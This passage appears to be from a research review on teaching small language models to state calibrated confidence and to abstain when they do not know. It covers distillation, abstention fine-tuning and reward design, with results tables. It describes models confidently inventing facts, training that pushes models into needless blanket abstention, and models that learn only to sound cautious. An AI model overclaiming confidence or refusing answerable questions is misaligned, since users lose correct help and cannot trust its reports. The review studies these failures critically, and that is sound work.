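Zhang and colleagues tested CaOPD with two forms of self-distillation. In self-distillation fine-tuning, or SDFT, the teacher sees a demonstration of a correct answer. The table gives results for two models on chemistry questions and on choosing the right software tool for a request. Each cell lists results for the original model, the model after SDFT, and the model after SDFT with CaOPD, in that order. The gap is mean confidence minus accuracy. "Strict ranking" is the probability that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one, with no credit for ties.

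| | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Gap in points | Strict ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, chemistry | 31.0% → 49.1% → 50.0% | 89.7% → 97.2% → 38.2% | +58.7 → +48.1 → −11.8 | 0.307 → 0.387 → 0.599 |
| Qwen3-8B, tool use | 64.7% → 67.6% → 70.6% | 97.1% → 99.6% → 69.9% | +32.4 → +32.0 → −0.7 | 0.396 → 0.085 → 0.555 |
| Olmo-3-7B, chemistry | 33.8% → 45.2% → 44.8% | 83.1% → 88.2% → 52.9% | +49.3 → +43.0 → +8.1 | 0.488 → 0.397 → 0.568 |
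| Olmo-3-7B, tool use | 54.4% → 67.6% → 72.1% | 91.1% → 98.1% → 89.1% | +36.7 → +30.5 → +17.0 | 0.351 → 0.503 → 0.580 |

In these figures, ordinary distillation narrowed the average gap between confidence and accuracy, although the paper says that it widens the gap. Mean confidence rose in every case, but accuracy rose by more. The gap also narrowed in all four cases with SDPO, the other form of self-distillation, in which the teacher sees one of the model's own successful attempts. The models were badly overconfident before distillation, and distillation did not correct this.

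They do show that distillation can damage discrimination. In Qwen3-8B, strict ranking on tool use fell from 0.396 to 0.085. This score gives no credit for ties, and with a mean confidence of 99.6%, most answers were probably tied near 100%. The low score therefore doesn't mean that the model ranked most wrong answers above right ones. If all the remaining pairs were ties, the AUROC would be 0.54, only slightly better than chance, and the confidence scores would barely help a developer choose which answers to withhold.

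But this did not happen in every case. After SDFT, strict ranking fell in two of the four cases and rose in the other two. After SDPO, it rose in all four. The tool-use accuracies in the table are all multiples of 1/68, which suggests that the test had only 68 questions, so small differences between these accuracies may be noise.

In the tool-use example that Zhang and colleagues print, the demonstration shown to the teacher ends with "Confidence: 1.0". The student's overconfidence may therefore come partly from copying a number the developers supplied, as well as from the certainty of a better-informed teacher. CaOPD removes both influences at once, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

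CaOPD improved strict ranking in all four cases and reduced calibration error without a clear loss of accuracy. In one example, a user asked for the text of Proverbs 18:24. Both versions of the model chose the right tool but added settings the user hadn't asked for, so both responses failed the test. The SDFT model's stated confidence was 1.00, and the CaOPD model's was 0.10.

The confidence figures were still some way from ideal. A model that always stated its overall accuracy as its confidence would have had a better (lower) Brier score than the SDFT version of CaOPD in three of the four cases. For Qwen3-8B on chemistry, for example, always stating 50% would give 0.25, while CaOPD scored 0.281. The SDPO version beat this baseline in all four cases. It was also more accurate on chemistry than the SDFT version, with 80.3% for Qwen3-8B, about the same as SDPO alone.

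Zhang and colleagues repeated the SDFT experiment on Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. After ordinary distillation, models of every size stated close to 100% confidence. Under CaOPD, confidence rose with accuracy. The two smallest models at first wrote their confidence in a usable format only 50–80% of the time, but the rate rose above 90% within about 100 training steps.

The 0.6B model is the most relevant to small students. With CaOPD, it got about 58% of answers right and had a mean confidence of about 30%. The paper describes this as an accurate reflection of the model's limits, but it is underconfident by 28 points. Underconfidence is safer than constant certainty, but the model could withhold many correct answers unless a developer adjusts the confidence threshold for answering.

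The training also carried over poorly to a different task. After Qwen3-8B was trained with CaOPD on tool use, its calibration error on chemistry questions was 0.358, better than the 0.599 after SDFT. But its strict ranking was 0.348, about the same as SDFT's 0.353. A model trained on chemistry had 95.4% confidence and 64.7% accuracy on tool use, almost the same as before any training. Zhang and colleagues argue that CaOPD teaches a general ability to turn internal uncertainty into stated confidence. These results give that claim only limited support, so a developer should include in training every kind of question the model will face.

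### When the teacher is larger than the student

*Task-Specific Knowledge Distillation via Intermediate Probes* provides the most direct measurement with a larger teacher. The teacher, a 7B Qwen model, was overconfident by about 30 percentage points on multiple-choice algebra problems. The student had 86 million parameters and could only choose among the options. When trained on the teacher's output probabilities, it took on much of the teacher's overconfidence, with a mean confidence of 48% and an accuracy of 26.6%.

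The paper's alternative, PROBE-KD, trains a probe to predict the correct option from the teacher's activations on each training problem, then uses the probe's probabilities as the student's target instead of the teacher's. The resulting student had a mean confidence of 35.5% and an accuracy of 29.4%, a gap of about 6 points, down from about 21.

The probe's average confidence was 52%, so the student didn't simply copy it. We would expect this from the example of the Victorian engineers. PROBE-KD uses forward KL, and a student that can't distinguish the problems will tend to average the targets, which lowers its confidence. But averaging can't be the whole explanation, because the student trained on the teacher's outputs remained very overconfident. The calibration of the targets also seems to matter.

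Even the better student's accuracy was not far above the 20% expected from guessing among five options. Matching average confidence to accuracy at that level doesn't show that the student can tell which of its answers are right. The paper doesn't report this ability, called discrimination, so its main lesson is that a student can inherit miscalibration from a teacher's outputs and that better targets can prevent much of it.

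A larger teacher can also give a student misleading feedback about its answers. Zhan and colleagues had students attempt each question 16 times, then checked whether the distillation objective, which minimises reverse KL, favoured the right attempts. On SuperGPQA, a difficult test of general knowledge, a wrong attempt by Qwen3-1.7B had a lower reverse KL than a right one on 59.7% of questions with an 8-billion-parameter teacher and 65.6% with a 32-billion-parameter teacher. On moderately hard maths problems, the figure was only about 35%. Reverse KL is summed over all the tokens in an attempt, so these results may partly reflect differences in length. Even so, a bigger teacher won't necessarily steer a student away from wrong answers.

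Zhan and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to adjust the teacher to suit a smaller model before distillation. They call this "calibration", but they don't compare confidence with accuracy. Qwen3-1.7B scored 45.7% on MMLU-Pro, another knowledge test, after learning from the unmodified 8B teacher, and 54.6% after learning from the adjusted one. When they adjusted the teacher in the opposite direction, the student's score fell to 12.3%, even though the teacher still scored 68.3%.

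They read the failures of these deliberately misled students and found many fluent, confident and false answers. They suggest that reinforcement learning had rewarded the teacher for guessing and that distillation passed the habit on. This is a plausible version of the mismatch argument, but the evidence comes from teachers they altered to be harmful, so it doesn't establish how often an ordinary teacher passes on overconfidence.

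Another possible cause is that developers often train the student on a single answer from the teacher. If the teacher gives one date with 70% probability and another with 30%, a single answer leaves out the other date. Cui and Pei (2026) studied this in *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?*, using biomedical questions with GPT-2 as the teacher and the smaller DistilGPT2 as the student.

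In one of their experiments, students trained on single answers produced a narrower range of answers than the teacher. In another, 20 students started with the same parameters and trained on the same text, and their answers varied slightly more than the teacher's. A possible explanation, which the experiments don't test, is that a student narrows its range when it memorizes individual answers but not when it generalizes across many similar questions.

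Training the students on three answers per question instead of one slightly raised their answers' average similarity to the correct ones, from 0.319 to 0.346. The students' variation also matched the teacher's a little better. But Cui and Pei measured how varied the answers were, and a student can give varied answers without knowing which are right. Matching the teacher's variety also isn't the goal if the student knows less than the teacher.

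None of these experiments measured whether a small student that writes its own answers from memory can rank right answers above wrong ones after learning from a larger teacher. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* likewise describes calibration transfer to smaller agents as "largely untested." For a first test, a developer could use existing methods to train one student to copy a larger teacher's answers and stated confidence, and another to copy the answers but state its own success rate. Comparing their AUROC on new topics, with both forward and reverse KL, would show whether replacing the teacher's confidence helps the student recognize its own gaps.

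## Training a small model to say it does not know

A student with a good internal signal may still answer every question, because ordinary training doesn't connect the signal to what it writes. Abstention training is meant to connect them. To show how much abstaining can matter, OpenAI compared two of its models on SimpleQA, the set of difficult factual questions on which Gemma 3 did poorly.

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
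|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |

o4-mini and gpt-5-thinking-mini answered about the same share of questions correctly, but o4-mini was wrong nearly three times as often. gpt-5-thinking-mini still gave more wrong answers than right ones. Under the scoring rule from Kalai and colleagues, with a penalty of one point per error, it would score −4 per 100 questions, slightly worse than a model that never answered. OpenAI hasn't published the size of either model or how it trained them, so the comparison doesn't show how to get the lower error rate from a small model.

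### Labelling questions by what the student knows

The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example replies. A developer asks the student a set of questions with known answers and checks which ones it gets right. The training data pairs those questions with their correct answers and all the others with "I don't know." The developer then trains the student to predict these replies token by token, as in pretraining.

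The data should include both known and unknown facts about the same person, so that the student can't pick the right reply just by recognizing the name.

Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) described an early version of this method in *R-Tuning*. They asked the model each training question once and compared its answer with the correct one. Their main method kept the correct answer in every training example and added "I am sure" if the model had got it right or "I am unsure" if it hadn't. This gives the developer both an answer and a confidence score, but it also trains the model on facts it doesn't know, which Gekhman and colleagues later linked to hallucination. In a variant, Zhang and colleagues replaced the answers to questions the model had got wrong with phrases such as "It is not known".

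They tried the variant on OpenLLaMA-3B, which has 3 billion parameters, using simple factual questions such as which country a politician is a citizen of. The table shows results per 100 questions, calculated from the paper's accuracy and answer rates.

| | Familiar topics: right / wrong / abstained | New topics: right / wrong / abstained |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 36 / 64 / 0 | 30 / 70 / 0 |
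| Ordinary fine-tuning | 61 / 39 / 0 | 39 / 61 / 0 |
| Fine-tuning with replaced answers | 37 / 8 / 55 | 18 / 23 / 59 |

On familiar topics, the abstaining model answered as many questions correctly as the original and made far fewer errors. But ordinary fine-tuning raised the number of right answers to 61, so the abstaining model missed many answers it could have learned to give. One likely reason is that the labels came from the original model, before it had practised this kind of question. A developer can reduce the problem by teaching the model the format before labelling the questions.

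On new topics, the 3-billion-parameter model abstained about as often but was much worse at choosing when to do so. Only 44% of its answers were right, compared with 39% for the model that answered everything. For models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, 70% and 76% of answers were right.

The same 3B model answered fewer than 6% of questions on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Abstaining this often was reasonable, because the original model had scored 21%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Many of the "known" labels in the training data must have come from lucky guesses.

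Labels made for the teacher would misplace the limits of the student's knowledge. For the two Gemma models that Aijaz and colleagues compared, the larger model's labels would train the smaller one to answer many questions it can't answer reliably and to abstain on a few that it can. The student's own labels also go out of date if later training changes what it knows, so abstention training should come after distillation and use new labels.

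Labels from the right model can still make the trained model too cautious on unfamiliar data. In *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward*, An and Xu (2025) applied R-Tuning to Llama3-8B with the same kind of simple factual questions. The share of questions it answered correctly fell from 68.4% to 26.3% on TriviaQA and from 65.3% to 14.6% on science questions. The original model could answer many of the questions on which the trained one abstained. The training set therefore needs both known and unknown examples of each kind of question that users will ask.

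### Borderline questions

If the student gets a question right only some of the time, a label based on a single answer depends on chance. The training data could contain either the answer or "I don't know", so two very similar questions can get opposite labels.

An, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Purging the Gray Zone*, remove most of these questions before training. Their method, GeoDe, works as follows:

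1. The model answers 10,000 questions, and a linear probe learns to predict from its activations which answers are right.
2. The probe scores a separate set of questions. A score far from its dividing line means that the activations clearly resemble those of known or unknown questions.
3. The developer keeps the 25% of questions farthest from the line and discards the rest.
4. Questions on the known side keep their correct answers, those on the unknown side get "I don't know", and the model trains on both.

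Some evidence suggests that the discarded questions are the noisy ones. For the tenth of questions nearest the line, the probe's AUROC was below 0.6, not much better than chance. When An and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on questions near the line instead of those far from it, its reliability score on TriviaQA fell from 77.6 to 73.2. This score, from 0 to 100, combines how well the model answers questions it got right before training with how well it abstains on those it got wrong.

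Discarding too many examples also hurts. Keeping only the farthest 6.25% gave a score of 68.1, probably because too few remained. A simpler filter, which kept a question only if ten sampled answers were all right or all wrong, scored 76.2, compared with 75.0 for R-Tuning with no filter. A developer who has already sampled several answers to map the student's knowledge can therefore get some of the benefit without training a probe.

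The table compares GeoDe with R-Tuning on smaller models. The training questions came from TriviaQA, so the other three tests show how well the result holds on other datasets.

| Reliability score | Qwen3-1.7B, R-Tuning | Qwen3-1.7B, GeoDe | Qwen3-4B, R-Tuning | Qwen3-4B, GeoDe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 68.7 | 69.5 | 74.6 | 76.9 |
| Natural Questions | 54.1 | 53.8 | 54.5 | 60.2 |
| SciQ | 69.9 | 75.0 | 71.8 | 72.1 |
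| SimpleQA | 10.8 | 12.7 | 18.7 | 19.5 |

The 1.7B model did slightly worse on Natural Questions, a set of queries people typed into a search engine, although An and colleagues describe the improvement as consistent across both sizes and all four tests. Most of the gains are small. The method seems worth trying on a small student model, but cleaner labels don't make the model much better at identifying which questions it can answer.

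Filtering also doesn't settle how the student should handle borderline questions. Whether it should attempt a question that it gets right 40% of the time depends on how harmful an error would be, and supervised training has no way to account for that. Suppose the student can't tell the questions in some group apart, and 60% of them are labelled "unknown". Training pushes its probability of replying "I don't know" towards 60%, so if it always picks the most probable reply, it will abstain on the whole group. The student therefore abstains when more than roughly half of the questions in such a group are labelled "unknown", whether an error is harmless or dangerous.

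A developer can move the threshold indirectly by changing the mix of examples. When An and colleagues raised the share of known questions in a training set of fixed size, the model gave more right answers and more wrong ones. Reinforcement learning offers more direct control over the threshold.

### Choosing a reward

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns r and a wrong answer costs w. If the model's chance of being right is p, its expected score from answering is

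p · 1 + (1 − p) · (−w) = p(1 + w) − w

Abstaining earns r for certain. Answering therefore pays when p(1 + w) − w > r, or

p > (r + w) / (1 + w)

The scoring rule that Kalai and colleagues propose is the case where r is zero. Here are three settings with w at 1.

| Right | Wrong | Abstain | Calculation | Answer if the chance of being right exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | −1 | −0.5 | (−0.5 + 1) / 2 | 25% |
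| +1 | −1 | 0 | (0 + 1) / 2 | 50% |
| +1 | −1 | +0.3 | (0.3 + 1) / 2 | 65% |

The reward for abstaining can be negative and still make abstention worthwhile, as long as an error costs more.

*Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested these settings on two small models, Granite-3.3-2B and Qwen3-4B. The questions came from medical entrance exams, with four possible answers plus "I don't know". Before training, with no option to abstain, Granite got 46.8% right and Qwen 67.5%. The table gives the results after training, rounded to whole percentages.

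| Reward for abstaining | Break-even chance | Granite 2B: right / wrong / abstained | Qwen 4B: right / wrong / abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49 / 51 / 0 | 61 / 39 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46 / 46 / 7 | 60 / 33 / 7 |
| 0 | 50% | 15 / 6 / 78 | 56 / 27 / 16 |
| +0.3 | 65% | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48 / 10 / 41 |

The formula explains much of this pattern. A blind guess among four options is right 25% of the time, so abstaining is never the better choice when the reward for it is −0.5, and neither model abstained at that setting. Granite switched from answering nearly every question to abstaining on most of them when the break-even point rose from 37.5% to 50%, past its overall accuracy of about 47%. A model that could not distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones would do much the same, because it would assign every answer the same chance of being right.

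Granite still had some ability to pick out questions it could answer correctly. With a reward of zero, it answered about 21 of the roughly 100 test questions and got about 15 right. With so few answers, its true accuracy when it answers could plausibly be anywhere from 50% to 86%. Because the test set is so small, differences of several points elsewhere in the table may also be noise.

Qwen's results give clearer evidence of judgement. With a reward of +0.3, it got 82% of its answers right, up from 67.5% when it answered everything. It gave up about 20 right answers per 100 questions to avoid about 22 wrong ones. That is a poor trade if a wrong answer is no worse than a missed one, but a good trade if wrong answers are much worse. Jha and colleagues suggest that larger models are less sensitive to the reward. Results from two models made by different companies can't establish that, and Qwen's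 higher accuracy would make it less likely to abstain under the same reward anyway.

Reinforcement learning can reward only what the model writes. On open-ended maths problems, the untrained Granite model almost never wrote "I don't know", so training had almost nothing to reinforce and the model never learned to abstain. Jha and colleagues therefore began by fine-tuning it on data where "I don't know" replaced a random 30% of the answers. After reinforcement learning, this version abstained on 39% of problems.

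However, the judgement of the model trained on random labels didn't improve. It got 57% of its answers right, whereas the version that went straight to reinforcement learning attempted every problem and got 66% right. Random labels can teach a model to say "I don't know", but they contain no information about when to say it. The rewards for abstaining also differed between the two runs, so the random labels may not be the only cause of the lower accuracy.

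### How a weak model slides into always abstaining

Training can make a model say it does not know far too often, even with a break-even point of 50%, which should leave it answering the questions it knows well. This happens because of how a common algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), turns scores into updates.

GRPO has the model answer each question several times, scores each answer, and compares each score with the group's average. Answers above the average become more likely and those below it less likely. If all the scores are the same, the model learns nothing from that question.

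Suppose a model gives seven wrong answers and abstains once, where a correct answer scores +1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1. The average score is −0.875, so the abstention is well above average. GRPO subtracts this average from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation, which gives the abstention an advantage of about +2.6 and each wrong answer about −0.4. If abstaining scored −0.9 instead of 0, the standard deviation would shrink in proportion and the advantages would be the same. In groups that contain only errors and abstentions, lowering the reward for abstaining therefore doesn't weaken the push towards it, as long as abstaining still scores higher than an error.

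That push does harm when it spreads to questions the model can answer, which can easily happen because "I don't know" is the same reply to every question. Once the model abstains every time, all its scores are equal and learning stops. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) call this the abstention trap in *KARL*. With one training setup, Llama-3.1-8B quickly reached 100% abstention.

The danger should be greater for a model that knows less. On questions as obscure as those Aijaz and colleagues used, most groups would contain no right answer, so training on them could only push the model towards abstaining.

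KARL changes the reward according to what the model can currently do. If at least one answer in a group is right, a right answer earns 1 point, while errors and abstentions both lose 1. If none is right, abstaining earns 1 point and errors lose 1. KARL makes this check during training, so the labels change as the model does. CaOPD updates its confidence targets in a similar way.

Training has two stages. In the first, half the questions use the new reward, and the other half use a simpler one that gives 1 point for a right answer and nothing for an error or an abstention. Under the simpler reward, if no answer in a group is right, all of them score the same, so the model isn't pushed towards abstaining. In the second stage, every question uses the new reward. When Gao and colleagues used only the simpler reward in the first stage, the model stopped abstaining altogether and never started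 again.

The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B on Natural Questions. The last two columns apply the scoring rule from Kalai and colleagues, per 100 questions.

| | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score, 1 point lost per error | Score, 9 points lost per error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 38.7% | 55.3% | 6.0% | −17 | −459 |
| Reward for right answers only | 56.3% | 43.7% | 0.0% | +13 | −337 |
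| Fixed reward (+1, 0, −1) | 34.9% | 11.5% | 53.6% | +23 | −69 |
| KARL | 42.7% | 16.7% | 40.6% | +26 | −108 |

Compared with the untrained model, KARL reduces hallucination without losing accuracy, as Gao and colleagues emphasise. But rewarding right answers alone raised accuracy to 56.3%, about 14 percentage points above KARL's. KARL scores best when one point is deducted for each error. With a nine-point deduction, the model trained with the fixed reward does better, though both score lower than a model that never answers.

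KARL's greater willingness to answer follows from its reward. Suppose the model makes eight attempts at a question, each with a chance p of being right, and can replace one of them with an abstention. Abstaining earns a point only if the other seven attempts are all wrong, which has probability (1 − p)⁷, while answering earns a point with probability p. Answering therefore earns more on average when p is above about 20%, which includes many questions that the model usually gets wrong. This threshold rises as more of the attempts become abstentions, but a developer who needs very few errors should still prefer a reward that explicitly penalises them.

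Gao and colleagues tested KARL on only two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters. On Qwen2.5-7B, the fixed reward led to 83% abstention and 11.9% right answers, while KARL led to 49.5% abstention and 26.3% right answers. The less accurate of the two models thus abstained more under the fixed reward, as the explanation predicts. Nobody has yet shown that KARL prevents this collapse in models with one or two billion parameters, where right answers would be rarer.

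An and Xu avoid the problem in another way. Their model always gives an answer and then says whether it is "sure" or "unsure", and the developer treats "unsure" as an abstention. During training, the model answers each question ten times. It earns a reward for saying "sure" if at least half of the ten answers agree with the one it gave, and for saying "unsure" otherwise. It earns a separate reward for being right. Because the model always gives an answer, it can't stop learning by declining to answer.

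With this method, Llama3-8B still answered 61.7% of TriviaQA questions correctly, compared with 26.3% after R-Tuning. However, a student's answers can agree and still be wrong. If it gives the same wrong birthday for Ayrton seven times out of ten, it earns a reward for saying it is sure.

### Questions that lack information

Some of the most encouraging results on small models involve questions that have no definite answer, such as one that asks for x² + y without defining y. In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B to abstain on such questions. They first fine-tuned it on 4,600 examples with reasoning written by DeepSeek-V3, then used reinforcement learning on questions of which about 30% were unanswerable. On an unanswerable question, the model earned 0.3 points for saying "I don't know" and another 0.7 if it correctly explained what was missing.

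The table gives results on their own test. "Needless abstention" is the share of answerable questions on which the model abstained.

| | Correct abstention | Needless abstention | Accuracy on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original 3B model | 9.4% | 18.8% | 48.8% |
| Original model with five examples in the prompt | 59.2% | 23.2% | 50.4% |
| Abstain-R1 | 68.1% | 20.4% | 57.2% |
| Trained with no penalty for needless abstention | 82.4% | 36.2% | 46.1% |
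| Trained without unanswerable questions | 4.4% | 0.5% | 67.5% |

Abstain-R1 abstained correctly more often than DeepSeek-R1, a far larger model that did so 52.2% of the time. It also explained what was missing for 55.1% of unanswerable questions, up from 0.6%. But the prompt alone accounted for most of the increase in abstention. After ordinary reinforcement learning, in which every training question had an answer, the model almost stopped abstaining (last row). Including unanswerable questions in training lowered accuracy on answerable ones by about 10 points.

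These results don't show that the model can detect which facts it lacks, and the reward may even train it not to admit ignorance. On an answerable question, a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong answer earned nothing, and "I don't know" lost 1 point. With r = −1 and w = 0, the formula gives a break-even point of −1, so guessing is always better than abstaining. The question about Ayrton's birthday has an answer, so under this reward a student that had never stored the date would do best by making one up. A developer who wants both kinds of abstention needs to reward abstaining on facts the student lacks too.

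In *AbstentionOPSD*, Li and Gu (2026) greatly changed a model's behavior by training it on a single question. The question is how much a 36-minute payphone call costs if the rate drops to 20 cents a minute after the sixteenth minute, but the initial rate is not given. Qwen3 models often mention such a gap in their written reasoning and then make up the missing number. The teacher is a frozen copy of the model with an added instruction to abstain if the question is unanswerable. The student does not get this instruction. It writes 32 attempts at the problem for each of ten updates, and each update uses reverse KL to move its token probabilities closer to the teacher's.

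The teacher and student start with the same parameters, so the teacher has no knowledge that the student lacks. This avoids the mismatch in knowledge that makes a larger teacher's confidence misleading. The table compares the student with the original model, both with and without the instruction.

| | Original model: correct abstention / accuracy | With the instruction | After training on one question |
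|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 53.5% / 84.7% | 69.6% / 82.6% | 64.1% / 83.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 47.0% / 90.6% | 74.8% / 90.3% | 86.1% / 87.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 47.8% / 92.1% | 78.7% / 90.0% | 85.9% / 89.1% |

Accuracy here means accuracy on the answerable questions. The 4B and 8B models learned to abstain more often than they did with the instruction alone, including on history and graduate-level science. When Li and Gu trained the 4B model on the payphone problem with the missing rate restored, the benefit disappeared. This supports their view that the benefit came from the missing information rather than from extra arithmetic practice.

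Two of the questions, on which the teacher and student barely disagreed at the start, gave almost no improvement. That makes sense, since the size of the disagreement limits what the student can learn from the teacher.

For the 1.7B model, keeping the instruction in the prompt worked better. Li and Gu report that the model's overall score peaked at 80.4% after the fourth update and fell to 73.1% by the tenth. They attribute the drop to growing caution, but the final model needlessly abstained on only 0.3% of answerable questions, the same as before training, so too much caution doesn't seem to explain it. A developer training a model this small should check it after every few updates, on questions kept separate from the final test.

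The experiment suggests that a model that already detects a problem may need very little training to act on it. It is less clear whether this extends to facts the model lacks. The text of the payphone problem shows that the rate is missing, but a question about a birthday gives no such clue. One could test this by instructing the teacher to abstain when it doesn't know a fact, training on one such question, and then using the student's own map to see where it abstains.

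### When training changes only the style

*Disposition Distillation at Small Scale* (Sadasivan, 2026) reports the clearest failure in this size range. Sadasivan tried to give five models with 0.6 to 2.3 billion parameters habits such as admitting uncertainty and checking their own work, but reports results from training the weights of only three.

Sadasivan fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B on 1,085 examples written by a chain of larger models, one of which added criticism and another honest statements of uncertainty. Sadasivan drafted a paper around two early results but found before releasing it that both were wrong. The student's score on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, had seemed to rise by 15.3 points, and a measure of how well it handled uncertainty by 33.9.

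The programming test had cut off every reply at 512 tokens. With twice that limit, the trained model scored 28.0%, below the original model's 36.0%. Another model had judged the uncertainty test and had given credit for cautious phrases even when they were inappropriate. When both versions were tested with the same instructions and settings, they scored nearly the same, 12.39 out of 25 before training and 12.07 after. The trained model had learned to write "let me reconsider", but when told that its first answer was wrong, it corrected itself in only 7.5% of cases, compared with 10.5% before training.

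Larger models also lost ability. Qwen3-1.7B fell from 83.5% to 67.7% on a programming test, apparently because 89% of the teachers' replies were essays and the student began writing essays about code instead of the code itself. After training on questions about French cooking, Gemma 4 E2B included 37.9% of the required facts in its answers, down from 45.2%. The training examples contained the right facts, so the loss can't be due to bad data. Sadasivan suggests that the student learned the style because it was the same in every example, while the facts varied. This fits the earlier calculation in which a student copies its teacher's assertive phrases more easily than the knowledge behind them.

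Sadasivan also tried to change the models' behaviour without training their weights. Weakening selected attention heads gave no reliable improvement in any of five attempts. A probe meant to detect Gemma's wrong answers reached an AUROC of 0.683 in cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on part of a data set and tests on the rest. On 193 new questions, it fell to 0.516, about the same as chance. Gemma's wording did not help identify wrong answers either, since it sounded confident in 91.4% of its correct answers and 90.5% of its wrong ones.

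The probe's failure is limited evidence against an internal signal. The probe was trained on only 100 long answers and had to predict whether each contained at least half of a list of required facts. A long answer can be partly right and partly wrong, and the activations at its last token may contain little information about how sure the model was of any one fact. The more successful probes read the activations before the model answered a short question, and those activations relate more directly to a single fact.

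The data in the training experiments never depended on which facts the student knew, so even a teacher that expressed its own uncertainty perfectly could only have shown the student how to sound uncertain. By contrast, supervised abstention training and the rewards in the Granite study both depend on whether the student's own answers are right. Sadasivan leaves open whether training on such outcomes would work, at least where a program can check them. The false gains show that a developer checking any result of this kind should give every version the same room to answer, use questions written after training, and count right and wrong answers separately from cautious wording.

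## Checking whether the model knows its limits or only answers less

A model gives fewer wrong answers whether it has learned when to abstain or abstains at random, so a test of boundary awareness has to distinguish the two.

### Abstaining at random also reduces errors

Suppose a student model answers 1,000 questions and gets 300 right. The table compares it with two versions that abstain on half the questions, one at random and one using an internal signal.

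| | Answers everything | Abstains at random | Abstains using a signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 300 | 150 | 250 |
| Wrong | 700 | 350 | 250 |
| Abstained | 0 | 500 | 500 |
| Selective risk | 70% | 70% | 50% |
| Score, 1 point lost per error | −400 | −200 | 0 |

Random abstention halves the number of errors and improves the score by 200 points, although the model has learned nothing about its limits. Selective risk, the error rate among the answers given, stays at 70%. But any model with a useful signal of when it is wrong can lower its selective risk by answering fewer questions, so comparing two models' selective risk is fair only if they answer the same share of questions.

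To make that comparison, a tester has the untrained model answer every question, ranks the answers by the best confidence score available, and keeps only as many of the top answers as the trained model gave. If the trained model still has a lower selective risk, training has reduced that risk by more than a confidence threshold could.

After training with KARL, the adaptive reward for abstention, Llama-3.1-8B answered 59.4% of Natural Questions, and 28% of its answers were wrong. A version rewarded only for right answers answered every question and got 43.7% wrong. Random abstention would have left that error rate unchanged, so KARL did better than random abstention would have. But the other version got more questions right in total, and if a tester kept only its most confident 59.4% of answers, they might contain fewer errors than KARL's.

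### Three models trained to abstain

*DECLINECRAFT* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) compared three abstention-trained models with the models they started from, using questions from a wiki about the video game Minecraft. For 700 questions, the answer was on the wiki by 31 March 2025. The other 300 concern later additions to the game, such as how many armour points copper horse armour provides. A search tool gave the models five passages per question from the older pages. The models could also answer from memory, but the newer facts should have been in neither the passages nor their memory.

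Correct abstention is the share of the 300 unanswerable questions on which a model responds that it doesn't know the answer. The attempt rate is the share of the 700 answerable questions that it tries to answer. The last column shows the correct abstention we would expect if each trained model had dropped some of its original attempts at random.

| Trained model | Correct abstention, before → after | Attempt rate, before → after | Correct abstention expected from random dropping |
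|---|---|---|---|
| Trust-Align 3B | 35.7% → 89.3% | about 98% → 43.6% | 71% |
| Trust-Align 7B | 57.0% → 89.7% | about 96% → 42.7% | 81% |
| Abstain-R1 3B, same prompt before and after | 75.7% → 87.7% | 75.9% → 73.1% | 77% |

Trust-Align 3B attempts about 45% as many answerable questions as its original model, Qwen2.5-3B. The original attempted 64.3% of the unanswerable ones. If Trust-Align 3B kept a random 45% of those attempts, it would attempt 29% of the unanswerable questions and abstain on 71%. It actually abstains on about 89%. Answering fewer questions at random could therefore account for about two-thirds of the rise in correct abstention, and the remaining 18 points suggest the model has some ability to judge which questions are unanswerable.

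The accuracy of the answers Trust-Align gave hardly changed, going from 50.3% to 52.2% in the 3B model and from 60.5% to 57.4% in the 7B model. Two effects seem to cancel out. Trust-Align attempted questions that were easier for the original model, rather than choosing at random, but answered them less accurately than the original model did. The original 3B model scored 43.2% on the 395 answerable questions that Trust-Align declined, which implies about 57% on the 305 that Trust-Align attempted. Trust-Align scored 52.2% on those 305. The 7B figures show the same pattern, with about 65% for the original model and 57.4% for Trust-Align on the questions that Trust-Align attempted.

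Thakur and colleagues conclude that training moves models along the trade-off between abstaining and answering, not beyond it. They measure this against a frontier set by 40 other configurations, each a model with its thinking switched on or off. At any given attempt rate, the frontier is the highest correct abstention that any of these configurations reached while attempting at least that many questions. Abstain-R1 doesn't exceed the frontier, because Gemini 2.5 Flash matches its 87.7% correct abstention and attempts more questions (78.7%). The Trust-Align models score slightly above 87.7%, but only by attempting far fewer questions than any other configuration, and the difference is within the margin of error.

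This frontier consists mostly of much larger models, and the original Qwen2.5-3B was far below it. Among configurations that attempted about 98% of answerable questions, the best had 73.7% correct abstention, about twice Qwen's 35.7%. So the trained 3B models moved closer to the frontier as well as answering less. But the frontier is easy to match at low attempt rates. Gemma 4 31B attempted 95.7% of answerable questions with 83.3% correct abstention. If it randomly dropped enough attempts to match Trust-Align 3B's attempt rate, its correct abstention would be about 92%, higher than Trust-Align's.

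Abstain-R1 is the best evidence that training helped. With the same prompt, training raised the model's rate of correct abstention by 12 percentage points and lowered its rate of attempted answers by only 3. The prompt alone had a larger effect, though, raising the original model's correct abstention from 35.7% to 75.7%.

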